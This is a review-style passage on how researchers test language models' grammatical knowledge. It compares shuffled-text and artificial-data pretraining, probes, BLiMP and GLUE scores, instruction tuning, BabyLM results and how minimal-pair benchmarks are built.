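The test may overstate how much a task needs word order, though. On CoLA, MRPC and RTE, the normal model did worse after shuffled fine-tuning than the model that had only ever seen shuffled sentences. The researchers suspect that a normal model represents shuffled and well-formed sentences very differently, so what it learns from the shuffled ones doesn't carry over. If so, part of the drop comes from the mismatch between fine-tuning and test sentences.

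### Testing the same models without fine-tuning

The models' results differed far more when Sinha and colleagues tested them on subject-verb agreement without fine-tuning. They hid the verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. They used three existing datasets. The first, collected by Tal Linzen and colleagues, consists of Wikipedia sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. The second replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech and inflection. The third consists of constructed minimal pairs, which test more than agreement.

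| Pretraining | Wikipedia sentences | Random substitutes | Constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 91.17 | 68.66 | 88.05 |
| Shuffled in chunks of up to four words | 66.93 | 69.47 | 70.66 |
| Shuffled word by word | 58.96 | 68.10 | 70.69 |
| Random words | 65.36 | 60.88 | 50.10 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the model pretrained on normal text scored 32 points higher than the one pretrained on shuffled text, about ten times the average gap on the fine-tuned tasks. The model pretrained on four-word chunks trailed the normal model by only 1.3 points on those tasks but by 24 on the Wikipedia sentences. The three models would have seemed nearly equal from their GLUE scores alone. These results strongly support the BLiMP paper's objection that a score after fine-tuning need not reflect what a model knew beforehand.

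A score of 59 percent may not be evidence of any knowledge of agreement, because the model pretrained on random words scored 65 percent on the same sentences, and its training text could not have taught it agreement. The dataset with random substitutes did not separate the models, but scores on it varied so widely between pretraining runs that a sizable difference could have gone unnoticed. The standard deviations were 11.6 points for the normal model and 14.4 for the shuffled one. A single dataset can therefore give a misleading result even without fine-tuning.

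### Probes and their baselines

Unlike fine-tuning, probing leaves the pretrained model unchanged. But a probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may have learned the grammatical property from them even if the model did not learn it in pretraining.

Sinha and colleagues trained probes to recover the links between words in a sentence's parse. On the Penn Treebank, a multilayer probe recovered 87.0 percent of the links from the normal model, 79.4 percent from the shuffled-sentence model and 80.1 percent from the model pretrained on random words. A simpler, linear probe recovered 66.5 percent from both the normal model and the one pretrained on four-word chunks, even though those two models differed by 24 points on agreement.

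In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) trained models similar to BERT on the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of British texts and conversations, and applied three kinds of test to them. Their probes covered five properties, including parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing. The table compares one of the trained models with an untrained, randomly initialized network of the same design, which provides a lower bound.

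| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Four GLUE tasks after fine-tuning, average | 68.5 | 88.2 |
| Probes, average | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| BLiMP, no further training | 50.0 | 83.4 |

The untrained network scored exactly at chance on BLiMP but well above zero on the other tests, because those tests train the network or a probe on labeled examples. Its probe accuracy was 73 percent, a score that could be mistaken for considerable grammatical knowledge if a trained model's result were reported alone. The probes also hardly distinguished the trained models. Across several ways of pretraining, their average accuracy stayed between 95.0 and 95.3, while BLiMP accuracy ranged from 80.1 to 84.2. Some of that range comes from the scoring method, which hides one piece of a word at a time, whereas the model with the lowest BLiMP accuracy had learned to predict whole words.

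Probes are more informative if the property depends on word order. In another set of probes by Sinha and colleagues, one tested whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It was right 81.8 percent of the time with the normal model and 58.4 percent with the shuffled one. But a probe for parse-tree depth did better with the shuffled model, at 40.2 percent against 36.0. Choosing the right property and comparing with untrained and shuffled models matter more than raw accuracy. Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

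### What shuffling leaves behind

The shuffled sentences still contained some information about word order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar et al., 2022) points out that the earlier team shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. "Unhappiness" could land anywhere in a sentence, but "un", "happi" and "ness" still followed one another. A model can learn from such words that tokens in neighbouring positions often belong together. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stay neighbours by chance.

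Shuffling the pieces instead removes much of this information, but not all. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so a word is a clue to how near the end of the sentence is. The researchers confirmed this with small models. When they drew all tokens at random from one frequency list, the position embeddings showed no pattern. When they used separate lists for short and long sentences, a pattern appeared.

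They also trained a classifier to tell from a model's representations of two words which came first in a normal sentence. With the largest training set, it was right 80 percent of the time with the normal model, 72 percent with the shuffled-sentence model and 50 percent with the model without positions. This isn't strong evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the classifier can succeed if the model merely keeps track of where each word stands, without knowing which orders English allows. The shuffled-sentence model's 59 percent on agreement suggests that it knew little about which orders are allowed.

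The shuffled model could probably learn so much from fine-tuning because it already kept track of positions. Ravishankar and colleagues gave the model without position embeddings new ones just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. Its scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped slightly. So fine-tuning could teach a model to use word order only if the model could already keep track of positions.

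They also fine-tuned the original models on tasks outside GLUE, mostly from SuperGLUE. The scores are accuracy, or F1 for CB, ReCoRD and MultiRC.

| Task | What the model decides | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC | which noun a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
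| CB | whether a text implies an embedded clause | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | which noun fits a gap, as in WSC | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA | which cause or effect is more plausible | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC | which answers to a question about a paragraph are right | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

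Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on the first six tasks and 1.75 on the last two. On WSC, the shuffled-sentence model did no better than one that ignores word order. One WSC example is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a model has to know who did the explaining, and it can't tell that from the words without their order. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50, shuffling removed more than half of the normal model's lead over chance.

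These results limit what one can conclude from the experiment with shuffled sentences, but they don't make GLUE a better test of grammatical knowledge. The shuffled model retained some information about word order, so the 3.3-point gap is not the full effect of removing it. The results also show that some fine-tuned tasks depend on what pretraining taught. But GLUE's tasks still look nearly as easy for a model that has never read an intact sentence of any real length as for one that has.

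### Pretraining on artificial data

A model pretrained on shuffled English still learns which English words occur together. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) instead pretrained small versions of RoBERTa on about 100 million tokens of numbers, so the models had no knowledge of English to carry over. They then assigned each number's representation to an unrelated piece of an English word and fine-tuned the models on six GLUE tasks.

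The numbers followed simple rules. In one dataset, every number had a matching copy elsewhere in the sequence, as in "5 8 5 2 8 2". In another, the matching pairs were nested like brackets, as in "5 8 8 2 2 5". For comparison, the researchers also pretrained models on English and on Kannada, a language spoken in south-western India. The table shows how many points each model gained over one without pretraining. The last column excludes STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, which had by far the largest gains.

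| Pretraining data | Average gain, six tasks | Average gain without STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Kannada | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| Matching pairs | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Nested pairs | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| Numbers with the pair frequencies of English words | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Random numbers | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Training a model to match numbers gave about 70 percent of the benefit of pretraining on English, or about half without STS-B. That task involves judging whether two sentences are similar, which probably has a lot in common with looking for matching tokens. Nesting the pairs of numbers gave no clear advantage, although nesting is the feature of the artificial data most like sentence structure.

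Chiang and Lee then tested the fine-tuned models on a harder version of QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They replaced the sentence with a copy of the question, so the right response was always no.

| Pretraining data | QNLI | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 64.8 |
| Nested pairs | 79.4 | 1.0 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 8.6 |
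| None | 62.1 | 0.1 |

The model pretrained on nested pairs scored five points lower than the English one on QNLI and 64 points lower on the altered version. It had evidently learned to predict "yes" whenever the words matched. Even the English model made this mistake about a third of the time. A model that always predicted "no" would get a perfect score on the altered version, so that test can reveal reliance on matching words but can't show that a model understands questions.

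After fine-tuning on QQP, all the models, including the English one, scored between 42.7 and 44.0 on a test of paraphrases from PAWS. In the experiment with shuffled sentences, even the model with shuffled pretraining reached 89.7 percent after fine-tuning on PAWS's own examples. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different versions of PAWS, different measures and models of different sizes. Still, they suggest that models learn to use word order from fine-tuning on PAWS but not on QQP.

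The researchers left out CoLA because its scores are unstable, but they had included it in an earlier experiment with one run per model. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (Chiang and Lee, 2020) reported average GLUE scores of 0.54 without pretraining, 0.66 with nested pairs, 0.67 with Kannada and 0.72 with English. The CoLA scores, in the same order, were 0.13, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.34. Only English pretraining helped on CoLA, as one would expect if judging English sentences requires knowledge of English that 8,500 labelled examples can't supply. Pretraining on Java code or protein sequences barely raised the average GLUE score, to 0.56 and 0.55, so not all structured data helps much.

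### Argument structure: a strength on CoLA, a weakness on BLiMP

A CoLA score may depend on English pretraining and also depend heavily on the fine-tuning labels. Two studies led by Alex Warstadt reached opposite conclusions about argument structure (which verbs can occur with which subjects and objects). For example, speakers accept "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" but not "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", because "boast" doesn't normally take a person as its object.

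Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, tagged CoLA's development sentences for 13 classes of construction and examined three models trained on CoLA, including BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. They found that the models had a "strong command" of complex argument structures such as "Sue gave Dan a book" and "The book was read". A year later, Warstadt and colleagues used BLiMP to test models that had not been trained on acceptability judgements, and all of them did relatively poorly on argument structure. GPT-2 scored 78.3 percent, compared with 90.0 for people. An LSTM scored 73.2 and Transformer-XL 69.5, close to the 71.9 of a model that only counts sequences of up to five words.

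Warstadt and colleagues noticed the contradiction and attributed it to fine-tuning. A large share of CoLA's sentences concern argument structure, so the earlier models had been trained on it directly. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also tested different models on different sentences. CoLA's tags record that a sentence contains a construction, not whether that construction makes it unacceptable. Some of BLiMP's sentences are also less clear-cut than their labels suggest, because verbs have secondary uses, as in "The spa boasts 10 pools". A direct test would be to train a classifier on CoLA without its argument-structure sentences and see whether it was still strong on argument structure.

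*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) suggests that the type of question matters too. It rebuilt BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs with content words of controlled frequency and scored models in three ways. The first was the usual method of comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. The second made the same comparison after introducing each sentence as grammatically acceptable, which raised the pretrained models' average accuracy from 76.8 to 79.7 percent. The third asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and checked which sentence gave "Yes" the higher probability. The table compares the first and third methods by average accuracy for six pretrained models, with no fine-tuning, on pairs made of common words.

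| Construction | Sentence probability | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a verb's object | 66.6 | 87.0 |
| Verbs that can describe causing something | 73.3 | 93.1 |
| Passives, first set ("avoided by Irene", not "responded by Irene") | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Passives, second set | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Question words that stand for a subject | 94.2 | 80.2 |

The models scored 12 to 20 points higher on argument structure when the researchers asked them for judgements, although the researchers had not trained them on any. Asking did not always help, as the last row shows. So part of the old contradiction may come from the difference between judging a sentence and assigning it a probability, rather than from training on CoLA. The comparison is imperfect because models from the 2020s were trained on far more text than BERT, possibly including linguistics textbooks and CoLA itself.

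### Instruction tuning

Most people now use models that have been trained after pretraining to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This instruction tuning creates the same problem as fine-tuning on GLUE, because a tuned model's score on a grammar test may reflect what it learned in pretraining or what tuning changed.

White and Arase compared three large models before and after tuning. The figures are average accuracy on pairs made of common, rare and very rare words.

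| Model | Probability, before | Probability, after | Asking, before | Asking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

Gemma had the highest score of all when the researchers asked it about the sentences. Its accuracy on the same sentences when judged by probability was 58.9 percent, not far above chance, which on its own would suggest that it had lost most of its grammar. They suggest that after tuning, the probability of a sentence presented on its own partly reflects a preference for dialogue format. They also describe the decline in probability accuracy as consistent, but their figures show a small rise for Llama, a small fall for Qwen and a large fall only for Gemma.

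Other comparisons find smaller losses. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests 42 models on agreement in 101 languages. With size and model family controlled for, tuned models scored 3.3 points lower than untuned ones. Gemma 3 27B fell from 90.2 to 85.8 percent, and Llama 3 70B from 90.2 to 89.3. The drops were smaller in English, where Gemma fell from 98.6 to 96.0, but its error rate there nearly tripled. Putting the sentences into a chat format did not help Gemma. In Urdu, *UrBLiMP* (2025) reports that the three smaller Gemma 3 models it tested, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, did significantly better before tuning.

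Tuning can also improve a grammatical choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares Qwen 3 models on two tasks before and after tuning. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in problems that involved arithmetic, but slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an". The untuned models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after choosing the wrong verb. The researchers think each version did better on the task closer to its training data.

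A model's answers about sentences may not draw on the knowledge it uses to produce them, so the higher of its two scores is not necessarily the better measure of its grammatical knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that a model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. If the model were consulting its own probabilities, its judgements should have matched them better. The paper concludes that the answers reflect real knowledge, but not the same knowledge that the probabilities reflect. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that this conclusion rests on failing to find an effect. If the conclusion is correct, accuracy in answering questions is poor evidence about the grammar a model uses when it writes.

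Further training can also change what a model writes separately from its scores on minimal pairs. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) describes training small models further with rewards based on how adults respond to children. Some of these rewards made the models' own sentences more grammatical but did not consistently improve their minimal-pair scores. A reward for grammaticality itself improved both, so the minimal-pair test could detect a gain.

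A tuned model's low score on sentence probabilities is hard to interpret without the untuned version's score on the same pairs. If the untuned version does much better, as the untuned Gemma 4 did, tuning has changed the probabilities, and asking the tuned model for judgements can show whether it still distinguishes the sentences. If both versions do badly on both probabilities and judgements, it is more likely that pretraining did not teach the distinction.

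## Comparing grammar and task scores as training text grows

A low score on a language-understanding task is weak evidence of poor grammar. Suppose a model has to decide whether "The glass fell onto the stone floor" makes "The glass broke" likely. It could handle the grammar of both sentences and still fail because it doesn't know that glass breaks. It could also have the necessary grammar and knowledge but answer from a simpler cue that happened to work in the fine-tuning examples. One way to separate these explanations is to test the same models on both grammar and tasks, and see which scores improve with more training text.

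### Four tests of the same models

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* compares the 12 small RoBERTa models that Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also tested, three for each amount of text, with the original RoBERTa, which learned from about 30 billion words. The researchers also included three untrained networks, and tested the models in four ways:

- ordinary probes for ten properties, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing
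- a stricter kind of probing, which trains the probe on growing portions of the examples and adds up its losses on each new portion, so that a property scores better if the probe can learn it from few examples
- BLiMP, with no further training
- fine-tuning on five SuperGLUE tasks (BoolQ, CB, COPA, RTE and WiC)

Results from both kinds of probing improved little beyond 100 million words of training text. The researchers estimate that the ordinary probes made 90 percent of their possible gains with fewer than 20 million words, and that probes for syntactic properties needed only about 10 million.

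BLiMP accuracy also rose early. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 79.7 percent, about 9 points below human accuracy. The original RoBERTa, trained on 300 times as much text, scored only 6 points higher. The table shows the average of the three models at each size for four of the 12 phenomena.

| Pretraining text | All of BLiMP | "This" or "these" with a noun | Subject-verb agreement | Islands | Quantifiers |
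|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 58.6 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 84.2 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| About 30 billion | 85.4 | 97.0 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
| People | 88.6 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks, scores improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only CB showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. A model trained on 100 million words could therefore be close to its final BLiMP score but still have most of its SuperGLUE improvement to come.

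That contrast holds for average grammar scores but not for every phenomenon. Accuracy on islands rose by 31 points, 14 of them after 1 billion words, a pattern much closer to that of the SuperGLUE tasks. The researchers report that 90 percent of the possible improvement on islands and related dependencies came between 1 million and 100 million words, but by their own scores only about 40 percent of the rise on islands had happened by 100 million. Accuracy on quantifiers hardly improved at any training size.

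Results on harder tests are also evidence against the idea that 100 million words are enough to learn English grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed small models on several benchmarks. They agree that models learn much of what BLiMP measures within 10 million words. But a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65 percent on PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions from the debate over innate grammar. On the PoSH-Bench items about forming questions, models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance.

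### What drives the later task gains

The researchers who tested the RoBERTa models infer that the grammatical features in their tests probably don't drive the later gains on SuperGLUE, though they still think a model needs those features to understand language. They suggest that common sense takes more text to learn, citing one of their ten probes, which tests pronouns that only everyday knowledge can resolve. Scores on that probe improved noticeably only when the training text grew from 1 billion to 30 billion words.

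This is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The suggestion about common sense rests largely on that single probe, whose results were noisy, and the stricter kind of probing apparently failed to learn the same task. The researchers also picked five SuperGLUE tasks on which they expected models of these sizes to differ, so the tasks are not a neutral sample.

The comparison also depends on fitted curves. For each test, the researchers rescaled the scores and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. With a maximum of 1, it has the form

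score(n) = 1 / (1 + (n₀ / n)^k)

Here n is the number of words of pretraining text, n₀ is the number at which the curve is halfway up, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is steepest at n₀ only when n is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In an invented example with n₀ at 3 billion and k at 1, a task's score is 0.09 at 300 million words, 0.50 at 3 billion and 0.91 at 30 billion. Each tenfold increase adds 0.41, but the first takes 2.7 billion additional words and the second takes 27 billion. "Fastest beyond 1 billion words" therefore describes the gain from multiplying the amount of text, and each added word may raise the score less than it would have earlier.

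The study included no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so if a fitted curve is steepest in that range, that result comes from the curve's assumed shape. The 30-billion-word model also differs from the smaller-data models in more than the amount of training text. Its text included news and web pages, while theirs came only from Wikipedia and self-published books. Some of the smaller-data models also had fewer parameters.

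The strongest reason for doubt is a result the paper itself discusses. Colin Raffel and colleagues trained another Transformer, T5, on different amounts of text but for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller datasets as often as necessary. With a dataset of about 500 million words, T5 did about as well on tasks like these as it did with 34 billion. The small RoBERTa models, by contrast, trained only until they stopped improving. Longer training may therefore have been able to replace some of the extra text they seemed to need.

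### Having a feature and relying on it

The task gains may also come late because a model can represent a grammatical feature long before it uses that feature to solve a task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using the same 12 small models and the original RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on examples that fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical and one superficial, then tested it on sentences where the rules gave different answers.

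In the table's simplified example, the grammatical rule is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the superficial rule is that the sentence contains "the".

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats who are eating mice purr | no | no | 0 |
| Test | Some cats who eat mice are purring | yes | no | 1 |
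| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | no | yes | 0 |

The training examples fit both rules equally well, so the test answers show which one the model learned. Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical features with five superficial ones, such as sentence length and capitalised words, to make 20 tasks. They scored each model from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the grammatical one). If a model assigns the two labels equally often, the score is twice its accuracy minus one, so 75 percent accuracy gives 0.5.

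A model can only prefer a feature that it can detect, so the researchers also fine-tuned every model on unambiguous examples of each feature and tested it on sentences built from different templates. Most models did almost perfectly, but models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two grammatical features. In the main comparison, the researchers left out any result where the model had failed the unambiguous version.

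When trained only on ambiguous examples, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial rule. Only the original RoBERTa preferred the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often chose the superficial one. So somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, the models began to rely on grammatical features they had already learned. The late gains on SuperGLUE came in the same range.

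The strength of this preference varied, though. When Warstadt and colleagues replaced a few training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule, models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched when 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the examples were of this kind, while those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3 to 1 percent. Models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. The preference also depended on the competing cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without such examples, but they had a strong tendency to follow capitalisation.

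Models can have more trouble avoiding shortcuts on real tasks than in the tests with ambiguous training. BERT adopted the word-overlap shortcut on MNLI although about a tenth of the relevant training examples contradict it. The tests use simple features, whereas deciding whether one sentence entails another requires combining syntax, word meaning and general knowledge.

These results show that fine-tuned scores are more useful than the shuffling experiments alone would suggest. BLiMP tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while a fine-tuned task can test whether the model uses that knowledge when an easier cue is available. The second ability may matter more to someone building a classifier. But an ordinary GLUE score doesn't isolate it, because the easy cue and the grammatical one lead to the same answer on most examples.

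### BLiMP and GLUE in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM competition provides a much larger set of models with scores on both benchmarks. Entrants train their models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers would have preferred to skip fine-tuning for the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks because it takes a lot of compute, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) explains that models this small can't reliably learn a task from a prompt.

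The table shows selected results from the 2023 round of the BabyLM Challenge (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*) and the 2024 round (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*).

| Round | Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Best baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 62 |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 | 74 |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85 | 78 |
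| 2023 | McGill-BERT | 100 million | 84 | 72 |
| 2023 | BootBERT | 100 million | 86 | 79 |
| 2023 | Original RoBERTa, for comparison | about 30 billion | 87 | 79 |
| 2024 | MLSM | 100 million | 69.6 | 74.8 |
| 2024 | BabbleGPT | 100 million | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 |

The two scores tend to rise together. Across the leading entries and baselines in the organisers' summary tables, their correlation is about 0.74 in 2023 (11 models) and 0.79 in 2024 (12 models). These are rough figures. The tables list only the best few models in each track, ranked by an overall score that includes both benchmarks, so the correlation among all entries could be quite different.

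The correlation also does not show that better grammar causes better task scores, since a better design or longer training could improve both. In 2024, models that used more computation in training had higher average scores. Despite the correlation, two models can rank in opposite orders on grammar and on the tasks. BabbleGPT beat MLSM by 8 points on BLiMP but scored 3 points lower on the tasks. In 2023, McGill-BERT was within 2 points of BootBERT on BLiMP but 7 points behind on the tasks.

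The BabyLM results also complicate the earlier finding that models need billions of words of training text to do well on tasks. BootBERT matched the original RoBERTa's task score with about a three-hundredth of the text. When GPT-BERT's training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words, its scores rose almost equally, by 4.9 points on BLiMP and 5.0 on the tasks. The mix of tasks partly explains the disagreement, because BabyLM includes GLUE tasks like sentiment and paraphrase as well as some of the harder ones from SuperGLUE.

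Repetition is probably another reason. ELC-BERT went through its 100-million-word training set more than 450 times, so it processed over 40 billion words. This fits the T5 result that many passes over a small text can replace a good deal of new text. Since 2025 the organisers have limited the words a model may process, including repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and 1 billion in the others, partly because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

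Repeated training may also help a model rely on grammar. The 2023 round included tasks from Warstadt and colleagues' test with ambiguous examples, and ELC-BERT averaged 0.47 on them, compared with 0.24 for the original RoBERTa. So a model does not need billions of distinct words to develop a preference for grammatical rules. However, Bazin and colleagues describe ELC-BERT's preference as weak and note that the large majority of entries favoured superficial rules.

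The small models fall furthest behind on world knowledge. The 2024 round added EWoK, a test of basic knowledge, such as physical and social relations, which compares the probabilities of sentences as BLiMP does. Most entries scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-BERT had the highest score, 58.4, even though it came within 2.5 points of the human score on BLiMP. These results suggest that models need less text to learn grammar than to learn about the world, and they are much better evidence for this than a single noisy probe. But GPT-BERT also scored 81.5 on the fine-tuned tasks, so those tasks can't depend heavily on the kind of knowledge EWoK tests.

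### A dialogue model and a French model

Two recent entries look like useful test cases for whether grammar and task scores can come apart, but in both the baseline needs checking.

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small Llama model on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. It scored 56.1 percent on BLiMP and 51.8 on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, while the BabyLM organisers' baseline scored 72.2 and 67.9. The dialogue model was about 16 points behind in both grammar and task performance.

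The comparison is also weak evidence about dialogue as training text. The baseline learned from the full BabyLM corpus, and a much larger Llama model corrected the baseline's writing during training. Padovani and colleagues did not train their own model on 10 million words of other text. In a study that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child-directed conversation or Wikipedia had the same BLiMP score, which suggests that the type of text may explain little of the gap.

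Vocabulary explains part of the gap. On Zorro, a set of minimal pairs that uses only words found in such conversations, the dialogue model scored 65.5 percent and the baseline 77.7, a gap of 12 points instead of 16. But the dialogue model was better at picking a child's real reply over a random one, an ability that neither BLiMP nor GLUE measures. It did so in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 58 for the baseline.

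The other case is a GPT-2 trained on 92 million words of French, described in *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026). It was entered in the 100-million-word track of the BabyLM competition, which now accepts training text in languages other than English (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The model scored 86.0 percent on minimal pairs written for Quebec French, but averaged 60.9 on five GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks that a language model had translated into French.

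The average task score can hardly depend on how well the model knows French grammar, although the pattern would also fit a model with good grammar and little else. The paper's comparison figure for the tasks, 61.2, comes from the same French model after fine-tuning on the original English examples. The model was pretrained only on French, yet it did as well on average with English tasks as with French ones. On MNLI it did much better in English, at 63.3 percent against 52.2, which may point to a problem with the translated examples.

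A fair comparison would need an English model of the same size and training, fine-tuned in the same way, and Wasserman and Beauchemin acknowledge they did not run one. They also trained only a small set of added parameters for each task and left the pretrained model unchanged, so their averages are not comparable with those of entries that adjusted the whole model. The paper also compares the 86.0 with the best scores on the English, Dutch and Chinese versions of BLiMP, the highest of which was 81.7, but those tests contain different sentences and may be harder.

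The same paper has a better example, without translation, of a low score that need not mean poor grammar. Wasserman and Beauchemin fine-tuned their model on a French counterpart of CoLA, whose sentences come from the same Quebec language guide as the minimal pairs. The model classified 69.7 percent of the sentences correctly, but always answering "acceptable" would have done about as well, since about 69.5 percent of them are acceptable. Its score on CoLA's usual scale was 13 out of 100, which alone would suggest almost no knowledge of French grammar, but it chose the right sentence in 86 percent of the minimal pairs.

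## Testing grammar directly with minimal pairs

The French model's minimal-pair score is better evidence of what it learned in pretraining than its classifier score, because a minimal-pair test uses probabilities the pretrained model already assigns, without training it on labelled sentences. The test also needs no access to a network's internal workings, so it is useful for comparing models of different designs, as Jumelet (2024) notes in *Finding Structure in Language Models*.

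A minimal-pair test takes four steps:

1. Choose a phenomenon and state the rule narrowly. "Agreement" is too broad. "A present-tense verb agrees with its subject even when another noun stands between them" is specific enough to test.
2. Build many pairs that differ only in whether they obey the rule, and have people check a sample.
3. Score both sentences of each pair with the pretrained model, without further training.
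4. Report the share of correct choices for each phenomenon separately, next to the 50 percent expected from guessing and a human score.

### Building the pairs

The two sentences should say nearly the same thing, since a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. Hu and colleagues give "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" as an example of a bad pair. The second is ungrammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model with excellent grammar might still give it the higher probability. Comparing it with "He went to the store himself" would be much fairer.

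Warstadt and colleagues generated BLiMP's pairs from templates. They labeled a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries with grammatical and semantic features, such as whether a noun is plural or what kinds of object a verb takes. For each of the 67 sets, a linguist's template specifies the order of the phrases, and a script fills the slots with suitable words. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

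Templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". The oddity affects both sentences in a pair equally, so the researchers argue that any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Natural text would avoid this problem but creates others. Earlier researchers had switched verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, which works only for testing agreement. Others had translated sentences into another language and back, which produces many kinds of error but gives no control over which ones.

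BLiMP's phenomena are often narrower than their names suggest. Ellipsis usually involves leaving words out, but both sentences of a pair must contain the same number of vocabulary entries, so the ellipsis sets cover only a few special cases. The sets on irregular verbs contain "broken" in the wrong place but never "breaked", because "breaked" was not in some models' vocabularies.

The number of pairs also affects how precise the score is. If a model is right on 80 percent of 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With 60 pairs, it is about 10 points.

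### Checking the pairs with people

For each set, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers judge five pairs, which came to 6,700 judgements. Like the models, the workers chose between the two sentences. The majority agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4 percent of the pairs, while individual workers agreed 88.6 percent of the time. A set stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with at least four of its five labels, a rule that excluded two further sets.

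The individual figure includes slips by people doing a quick task for 25 cents. If slips were the only cause of disagreement and were spread evenly across the pairs, a majority of 20 people would almost never contradict a label. The majority contradicted the label on 3.6 percent of the pairs, or about a dozen of the 335 in the sample, so BLiMP probably contains some pairs that most speakers would label the other way. The usual human score for BLiMP is the individual figure, so a model that scores 90 percent agrees with the labels more often than a typical crowdworker does, but less often than the majority vote does.

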